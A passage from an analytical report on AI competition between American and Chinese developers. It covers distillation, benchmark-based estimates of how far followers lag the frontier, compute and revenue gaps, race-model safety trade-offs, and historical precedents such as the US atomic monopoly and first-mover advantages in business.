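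Restricted release also has drawbacks for the leader. With fewer customers, the leader earns less and learns less from real use, which weakens the loop in Sytsma's model from deployment back to better AI. And by announcing what Mythos Preview could do, Anthropic showed every rival that such a model was possible.

Leaders can prevent some of this copying by using their best models only for their own research. Rivals then can't copy those models' answers, and the leader's next model may arrive sooner. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, has warned that China's gap with the US may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

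Keeping a model private does not stop staff from leaving or spies from stealing it. It makes security more important, because theft becomes the only way to get the model itself. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, for models already public, the US agencies recommended that developers detect distillation, alter the responses that distillers receive, and share intelligence with each other. These steps may slow copying, but a company that sells answers to millions of customers cannot easily keep all those answers from a determined rival.

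### Matching the leader and passing it

A follower that only copies the leader can shrink the gap by copying faster, but it will stay behind. If the leader improves by 2 points a month on some scale and the follower reproduces each improvement seven months later, the follower is always 14 points behind.

To pass the leader, the follower needs improvements that the leader does not copy. If these add half a point a month, the follower closes the 14-point gap after 28 months and then moves ahead. The gap stays the same if the follower publishes its improvements and the leader adopts them. Open release may therefore help Chinese developers win users while making it harder for them to take the lead.

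Epoch AI expects followers to find new methods more slowly than leaders, because testing ideas takes compute. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and reasoning models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a Chinese model on answers from OpenAI's o1, a method called distillation. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

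Copying can still help a follower overtake the leader. A developer that saves money by copying can spend more on its own ideas, and one that is close behind needs only a modest breakthrough to move ahead. A student model can also learn from many teachers. The US agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, and a student that combined their different strengths might beat each of them at something. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student beyond what it learned from any teacher. A follower that uses distillation can therefore still take the lead, but it has to make the advance that puts it ahead itself.

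### A smaller prize in more hands

Diffusion shrinks the winner's advantage, W, which can make restraint possible, as in the RAND game. But each new holder of a dangerous system might misuse it or lose control of it.

Suppose that a race for exclusive AI carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Diffusion makes the race less intense and cuts this risk to 5 per cent, but each holder adds an independent risk of 1 per cent. The total risk is about 7 per cent with two holders and just under 15 per cent with 11. With 12 or more, it is higher than it was without diffusion. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how the technology spreads. Theft by one rival adds one holder, while an open-weight release adds anyone with enough chips to run the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

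Copies may also be less safe than the originals. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic does not report testing this, but the danger is clear for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A leader could instead sell access to its models while keeping the weights. The follower would share in the benefits, and the safeguards would stay in place. But the leader can withdraw access, and foreign customers saw how quickly that can happen with the US government's order in June 2026. A rival that expects to lose access in a crisis will not count that access as part of the value of second place.

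The effect on the leader's caution is harder to judge. Epoch AI notes that if followers could copy innovations without paying for experiments, leaders would have less incentive to do research. This argument is weaker for safety research, since a leader benefits when a rival adopts methods that prevent a shared disaster. Time is the greater problem, because a leader that spends six months on testing may lose its whole lead if rivals are six months behind.

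In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by W, the size of the prize. Diffusion can shrink both. With a lead of 0.5 and W at 1, safety is 0.5. When copying cuts the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.1 if W stays at 1, remains at 0.5 if W falls to 0.2, and rises to 1 if W falls to 0.1. Diffusion therefore makes this leader more careful only if it shrinks the prize by a larger proportion than it shrinks the lead.

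Distillation and restricted release together could instead make the leader less careful. Followers copy today's public models, which keeps the race close, while each side expects the winner to keep its most powerful system to itself. The lead is then small and W is still large, and in this model the leader takes the least care under those conditions.

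## How far behind the leader AI followers have been

Published estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. For most of these estimates, the analyst takes the follower's best model on a given day, notes its score on a set of tests, and counts how long ago the leader first reached that score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on it, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists lags for narrower skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing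 company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time.

| Source | Follower | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | Daily average, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, visual reasoning | September 2026 | 7 months |
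| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese and open-weight models have lagged the frontier by similar amounts. The amounts are not identical, because American companies publish weights too. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

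### A lag that moves in jumps

A follower's measured lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no other open model passed K3 over the next 100 days, the lag had reached 195 days by 4 November, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. By 3 December it had grown to 93. A lag measured on release day, like Raschka's 64-day figure, is therefore lower than one averaged over every day, like Epoch AI's.

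Rankings jump in the same way. On 23 October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth of 215 models. Before K3.1 Pro's release, the best open model had trailed by 12 points, writes the Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By early December, newer closed models had widened the gap to 11 or 12 points again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Whether a headline says China is catching up or falling behind may therefore depend mostly on when it was written.

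### The race among American companies

The gaps between the leading American companies are smaller. The next table applies the look-back method to Epoch AI's scores for models released in April 2026.

| Model | Developer | ECI score | When a rival first reached that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | 19 February 2026 | 56 days |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 62 days |
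| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 | 18 November 2025 | 153 days |

First place also changes hands often. On Epoch AI's index, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google DeepMind six times between March 2025 and March 2026, and neither kept it for more than about seven months. Some of these leads were too small to mean much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by less than one point, and an earlier version of the index ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher. According to She's account, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns in first place in the autumn of 2026.

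Each company in first place had the best model available to help with its research, yet each lost the lead within months. This counts against the idea that a small lead in AI already reinforces itself. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between states, because staff and ideas move more easily between San Francisco companies than between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 was American, and an American model, Claude Fable 5.2, led Raschka's ranking in December 2026.

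### Why the figures differ

Kimi K3 received very different assessments within about a week of its release in July 2026. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It also beat both on a front-end coding test, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. Then UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found it well below the frontier at hacking. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

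This is partly because easy tests hide differences between models. In CAISI's results, the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested, depends heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
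| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

CAISI combines its tests into a scale on which every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves an easy task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99.6 per cent of the time, and the two look almost equal. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a harder task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93 per cent of the time.

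Test questions can also leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind, while CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance, found a lag of eight months.

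But CAISI's table alone does not prove that DeepSeek trained for the public tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model with a similar overall score, shows nearly the same pattern. It scored 93 per cent on the mathematics contest, 73 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, 41 per cent on PortBench and 32 per cent on the hacking challenges. Either both developers tuned their models in the same way, or the private tests are harder.

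The lag also depends on the skill. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it was 64 days behind on Raschka's general index. But when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its ability to attack simulated networks, it did about as well as an Anthropic model from June, a lag of about five months (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Gaps measured in percentages can mislead more than gaps measured in months. The gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 per cent by March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as reported by The Next Web (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent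 without any change in the models' abilities. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small difference, but it reflects which answers people like, and most users do not set tasks as long as a week of programming. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. Those percentages are similarly hard to convert into time or usable ability.

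The measured lag depends on how catching up is defined. In Epoch AI's four-month estimate, an open model has caught up with an older closed one if the difference between their scores could be statistical noise. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

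All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader withholds each model for three months and the follower releases immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Followers can withhold models too, but Epoch AI expects the measured gap between open and closed models to be too small, because leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best systems. These unreleased models matter most for whether a lead helps a company get further ahead, since the company can use them to build their successors.

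Together, these problems make the lowest figures the least reliable. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the lag in 2026, though the gap is shorter just after a strong Chinese release and longer on hard tasks that developers have not seen.

### From months to capability

The same lag in months can mean a small or large gap in capability, depending on how fast the leader has been improving. Suppose that every six months, better software doubles the useful work AI can do on the same chips. A follower six months behind then gets half as much work from each chip as the leader does. If the doubling takes only a month and a half, the same lag contains four doublings, and the leader gets 16 times as much work from each chip as the follower.

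| Lag | Leader's advantage, doubling every 6 months | Leader's advantage, doubling every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 4 months | 1.6-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 8 months | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |

The slower rate is Eth and Davidson's estimate for recent years, and the faster one is four times as high, which is the speedup Sytsma supposes automated research would bring. At the faster rate, a follower would have to cut its lag from six months to six weeks to keep the leader's advantage at twofold.

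Between May 2024 and April 2026, the lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier fell by more than half in months, while the gap in capability scores almost doubled. The longest lag Epoch AI measured was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best American model reached 130 a month later, so the gap was roughly 4 points. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was only about five months behind, but it scored 151.6 while OpenAI's newest model scored 159.4, a gap of nearly 8 points. The gap grew despite the shorter lag because frontier scores had been rising much faster since an acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024.

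Comparing only two dates is weak evidence, and the average gap has changed less. Epoch AI estimated the average gap for open-weight models at 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of economic or military power. An 8-point lead today could be worth less than a 4-point lead was in 2024 if returns to better AI diminish, or far more if they jump at a threshold.

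### Chips, revenue and use

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 14 per cent for China also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

If software efficiency doubles every six months, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute should be about 17 months behind. The measured lag is less than half that. Copying explains some of the difference. The national totals also exaggerate the disadvantage of any one Chinese developer, because several American companies share the American chips and use many of them to serve customers.

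The lead in chips may last longer than the lead in models. AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets, unlike data centres, leak too easily for a big US-China gap in methods to last. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

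Even within chips, some gaps are closing while others are widening. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

How long the chip lead lasts depends partly on US export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The size of today's gap is therefore a poor guide to how long it would last without export controls.

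The gap in revenue is even wider than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models is more about economics than ability, because investment follows revenue. This is the hardware loop in Sytsma's model, where a richer leader buys more chips. A follower that matches the leader's models every few months but earns a tenth as much may find each new model harder to pay for, unless its government or a profitable parent company covers the cost.

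But revenue is a poor measure of how much people use Chinese AI, since anyone with enough chips can run Kimi without paying Moonshot. The United States also doesn't lead in every kind of deployment. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's account of the AI Index. If AI proves most valuable in manufacturing, a country some months behind in models could be ahead in using them, which is close to Fearon's point about defence industries.

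### Persistence so far

American developers have kept their overall lead, and no Chinese model had taken first place on the general indices by December 2026. But individual American models have stayed ahead for much less time. Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 and have usually taken four to eight months to match more recent models.

It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025. Both may be right, because DeepSeek released an ordinary model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the next month, but a trend that starts from either date is weak evidence. Epoch AI's estimate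 of the average lag for open models rose from three months to four. For hacking, AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since then.

This record counts against the view that a lead of a few months in AI has so far reinforced itself enough to leave a determined follower behind. It does not show that leads fade on their own. The gap could stay fairly constant because the lead would persist without further effort, or because new American spending keeps renewing a lead that would otherwise fade. Distinguishing these explanations would require a period when the leader stopped working to stay ahead, and the data include no such period.

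The record is even less informative about a world in which AI does most AI research, because people still did most of it in the years these figures cover. The look-back method would also be slow to detect the change. Suppose the follower starts six months behind and both sides double their software efficiency every six months. In month 0 the leader automates its research, which cuts its doubling time to a month and a half, while the follower's stays at six months.

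| Month | Leader's advantage | Measured lag | Time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 5.7-fold | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 | 16-fold | 6 months | 24 months |
| 12 | 128-fold | 10.5 months | 42 months |

The measured lag stays the same for the first half-year, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader passed before speeding up. Over the same period, the leader's advantage grows eightfold.

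If the follower automates its own research in month 6 and speeds up just as much, the advantage stays at 16-fold and the lag at six months, but if it never does, the advantage keeps growing. The lag measured in month 6 is the same either way, so nobody could use it to predict which will happen.

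## How long past technological leads lasted

The record for AI covers only a few years, but the record for earlier technologies is longer and includes leads that have ended. The closest precedent for the winner-take-all argument is the American atomic monopoly, when the United States had nuclear weapons and its main rival, the Soviet Union, did not.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the American nuclear monopoly and the 1948 Berlin crisis, gives the size of the American arsenal in each year.

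| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The United States would have struggled to deliver even these. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they could reach the Soviet Union only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. All the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

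Secrecy hid the problem from war planners. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, one early plan called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when the United States had nine. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 and, a witness recalled, "looked grim and gray". An estimate at the time put the number of bombs needed to defeat the Soviet Union at about 400. At its 1948–1949 growth rate of 120 bombs a year, the United States would have reached 400 in 1951, two years after its monopoly ended.

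The Soviet Union could also counter American atomic weapons with conventional forces. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month, while the Western powers could muster about ten in Europe. American intelligence thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in six months, or in two by some estimates. American planners therefore expected to retreat to Britain and the Suez area, bomb the Soviet Union slowly, and raise an army to come back. They did not expect the atomic campaign alone to win the war.

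The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful. He accepted Truman's refusal of a Soviet occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped his demands on the Turkish Straits. He did blockade West Berlin in June 1948, but he left the air routes open and did not jam the radar that guided the American airlift. He ended the blockade the next year without stopping the creation of a West German state. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to the bomb, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when they planned the blockade. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to avoid a war, having just lost more than 20 million people in World War II.

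The American nuclear monopoly did not push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or stop its bomb programme, so the winner's advantage, W, was well below 1. In 1946, American leaders also offered to give up their bombs once international inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

The American lead gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that "the balance has been broken" and ordered a crash programme, although the Soviet economy was in ruins. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. If the theft saved two years, the American monopoly would have lasted about six years without it, long enough for the United States to build the 400 bombs its planners wanted.

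The lead in hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than atomic bombs, was shorter. The United States tested its first on 1 November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb. The lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts. It also gave the United States less of an advantage, because the Soviet Union already had atomic bombs and the first American device was far too heavy to use as a weapon.

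### Why nobody struck first

Some Americans and their allies wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war was widespread among American air planners, but they were often cryptic about it because it offended a strong national belief in never striking first. In 1950, after the Soviet test, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace. The government disowned his speech and suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, for similar remarks.

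Advocates of preventive war lost the argument only partly because of moral objections. A policy paper for Truman in April 1950 concluded that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. The political scientist George Quester wrote that the people who most feared Soviet intentions were also the most reluctant to threaten preventive war before America had a larger arsenal, because they thought Stalin might accept the loss of a few cities and fight. The passage, from his book *Nuclear Monopoly*, is quoted in the forum discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*.

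The United States therefore lacked the means to exploit its monopoly until after the monopoly had ended. This is good evidence that a lead in technology can be much larger than the lead in usable force. It is weaker evidence that a leader will hold back when it could win with few losses, since the United States never had that choice.

### Which weapons rivals can copy

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. He studies aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battleship fleets and suicide terrorism. A costly innovation that fits existing forces will spread to other rich states, but one that needs new training, careers and doctrine may stay with a few, even if many could afford it. States that cannot adopt an innovation may look for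 an alternative, such as an alliance with a state that has it.

By this reasoning, the atomic bomb was a poor basis for lasting dominance. It was extremely expensive, but an air force that already flew heavy bombers could use it without reorganising, so a large state willing to pay could acquire one too. Aircraft carriers required much more organisational change, because a navy had to learn to fight with aircraft instead of guns.

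The organisational half of the theory is harder to test. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age to measure how flexible it is, and critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argue that its size would be a better guide. AI would raise a similar problem, since it is easy to call an army or ministry adaptable after it has adapted.

Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that copying weapons has become harder for everyone because weapons have become so complex. Imperial Germany set out to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete, and had a comparable ship in service about three years later. China set out to match American stealth fighters, and its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli think China still struggles to equal American performance, despite cyber espionage and access to a global market in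 components. Much of the necessary skill is engineers' unwritten know-how, and "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," as the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors put it in a remark that Gilli and Gilli quote in an article for War on the Rocks.

Two cases cannot establish a trend, and Germany in 1906 was already an industrial leader, whereas China began its fighter programme far behind. The leader also seems to fare less well across a wider range of weapons. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of China's current military capabilities to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology, and cites a 2021 Pentagon report that put China "at, or near, the frontier of numerous advanced technologies". But MITRE agrees that advanced technologies are difficult to copy.

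If Gilli and Gilli are right, a lead in chips should outlast a lead in AI models, because making chips, like making fighter jets, depends on specialised suppliers and years of accumulated skill. The gaps measured in 2026 fit that pattern.

### Inventing first and using widely

Followers can also catch up in ways other than military copying. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that long-run economic power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, have uses in almost every industry. Wellisz's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024) contrasts this view with the older "leading sectors" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits of being first.

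Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the second, which began in the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in important parts of electronics but did not overtake the United States, though many Americans had expected it to. Ding's explanation is that American firms adopted computers more widely.

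A reviewer in Asia Policy (2025) calls Ding's answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying". Its three cases leave room for rival explanations, such as the size of the American market. The theory also concerns economic growth over decades, so it cannot rule out a quick military victory by whoever is first. But if it is right, a state could be first in AI and still eventually fall behind a rival that used AI in more factories and offices.

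*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries, and finds an average delay of 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average of 41 years, though the delays vary enormously.

| Technology | Invented | Average delay (years) |
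|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies generally spread faster, though solar power is an exception. The method may exaggerate the trend, because data that end in 2023 cannot show a 40-year lag in adopting 4G, and the 4G average covers only 32 countries.

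Countries can also have a technology without using it heavily. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. Mobile networks reverse the pattern. Developing countries are at 135 per cent of the advanced-economy level for 4G, but that figure measures how many people are within reach of a signal, not how much they use it. An earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use converged by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

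These averages include many poor countries that were not trying to overtake anyone. A great power that feels threatened catches up much faster, as the Soviet Union did. The averages are a better guide to depth of use, where a follower may remain behind for decades after it has the technology.

### Firms that moved first

Business researchers have far more cases to work with. Early studies found that the first company in a market kept about 30 per cent of it, well ahead of later entrants. Many of these studies used a database that included only surviving companies and let them report whether they were pioneers, and 52 per cent said they were.

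Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used articles and books written when each market was new to identify the pioneer, the first company to sell, in each of 36 product categories, from sewing machines to video games. They included pioneers that had failed. They also looked at the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow. Early leaders entered 13 years after pioneers on average.

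| Outcome | Pioneer | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leads the market | 11% | More than half |

In markets that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years. Leaving out pioneers that failed nearly doubles the pioneers' average market share, to 19 per cent, which shows how much earlier studies overstated pioneers' success by counting only survivors.

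In their 2012 review of the field, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis define markets. They consider Xerox the pioneer of plain-paper copying, while Golder and Tellis count it as a late entrant in copiers. The objection is reasonable, but changing that one case would only raise the number of pioneers still leading from four to five out of 36.

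Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that first movers often do gain an advantage, mostly in market share, but only when something specific protects it. They name four protections: technology that rivals cannot copy, scarce resources that the pioneer can buy up, customers who would find it difficult or expensive to switch, and products that become more valuable as more people use them. But in one study of 45 products that they cite, pioneers generally survived for less time where the last protection was strong, although it helped large pioneers and those with radically new products.

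Despite these protections, followers save money and avoid mistakes. Edwin Mansfield's 1981 research, described by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that copying a patented innovation cost about 65 per cent as much as developing it, and that rivals copied 60 per cent of such innovations within four years. Across 46 major products, the average time before the first competitor arrived fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. On average, pioneers earn higher profits than followers for 12 to 14 years, and lower profits after that.

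Some leaders renew their advantage. Samsung was first with several generations of memory chips, earned high profits at the start of each, and spent them on being first with the next. This is a commercial version of the hardware loop in Sytsma's model. Minicomputer makers, by contrast, lost their advantage. Digital Equipment Corporation dominated that market until personal computers replaced its product.

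This evidence counts strongly against treating first place as valuable in itself. It is less relevant to military dominance, because a company normally can't use a five-year lead to ban its competitors, as a militarily dominant state might.

### When a lead did bring long dominance

Britain kept its industrial lead for most of a century. It mechanised textile production from the 1770s, and the United States did not pass it as the largest manufacturer until late in the nineteenth century. Britain failed to keep its engineers at home, but other countries were still slow to copy it because they had to build mines, railways and engineering workshops. Many lacked both the capital and the skilled workers.

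Yet Britain never dominated the other great powers of Europe. It needed large allied armies to defeat Napoleon, and Germany was challenging its navy before 1914. Its long lead in production brought it wealth, sea power and an empire, but states that could copy British methods remained independent.

Colonial conquest is the better precedent for a decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns lost about 50 men and killed around 10,000 of its opponents. In such cases, the conquerors were decades or centuries ahead in ships, metals, guns and organisation all at once. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, so even his victory was not due to technology alone.

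These conquests lasted partly because the winner completed them before the loser could adapt, and then controlled the loser's government, trade and access to weapons. States that stayed independent long enough had time to adapt. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but Japan defeated Russia half a century later.

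Comparing a state that has superintelligence to the Conquistadors therefore assumes a very wide gap and a quick victory. It also assumes that the loser, like the Aztecs and the Sudanese, has no equivalent of today's nuclear forces. A lead of several months over a nuclear power looks much more like the American lead in 1945 than the Spanish lead in 1519, unless those months contain decades of normal progress.

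### How far the past is a guide

The cases in which one great power led another can be compared, but they are too few and too different to average.

| Lead | Time until the main rival had its own | Did the leader dominate the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| British industry | Most of a century | No |
| *Dreadnought* battleship | About 3 years | No |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | No |
| Hydrogen bomb | 9 months to 3 years | No |
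| Stealth fighter (F-22) | About 12 years | No |

None of the five leads brought lasting dominance, but five cases are too few to be conclusive. Even if each lead had a 45 per cent chance of bringing lasting dominance, all five would fail to do so about one time in 20. The cases are also not independent, since nuclear weapons helped to protect the follower in the last two. Only the atomic bomb gave its owner a monopoly on a wholly new kind of weapon.

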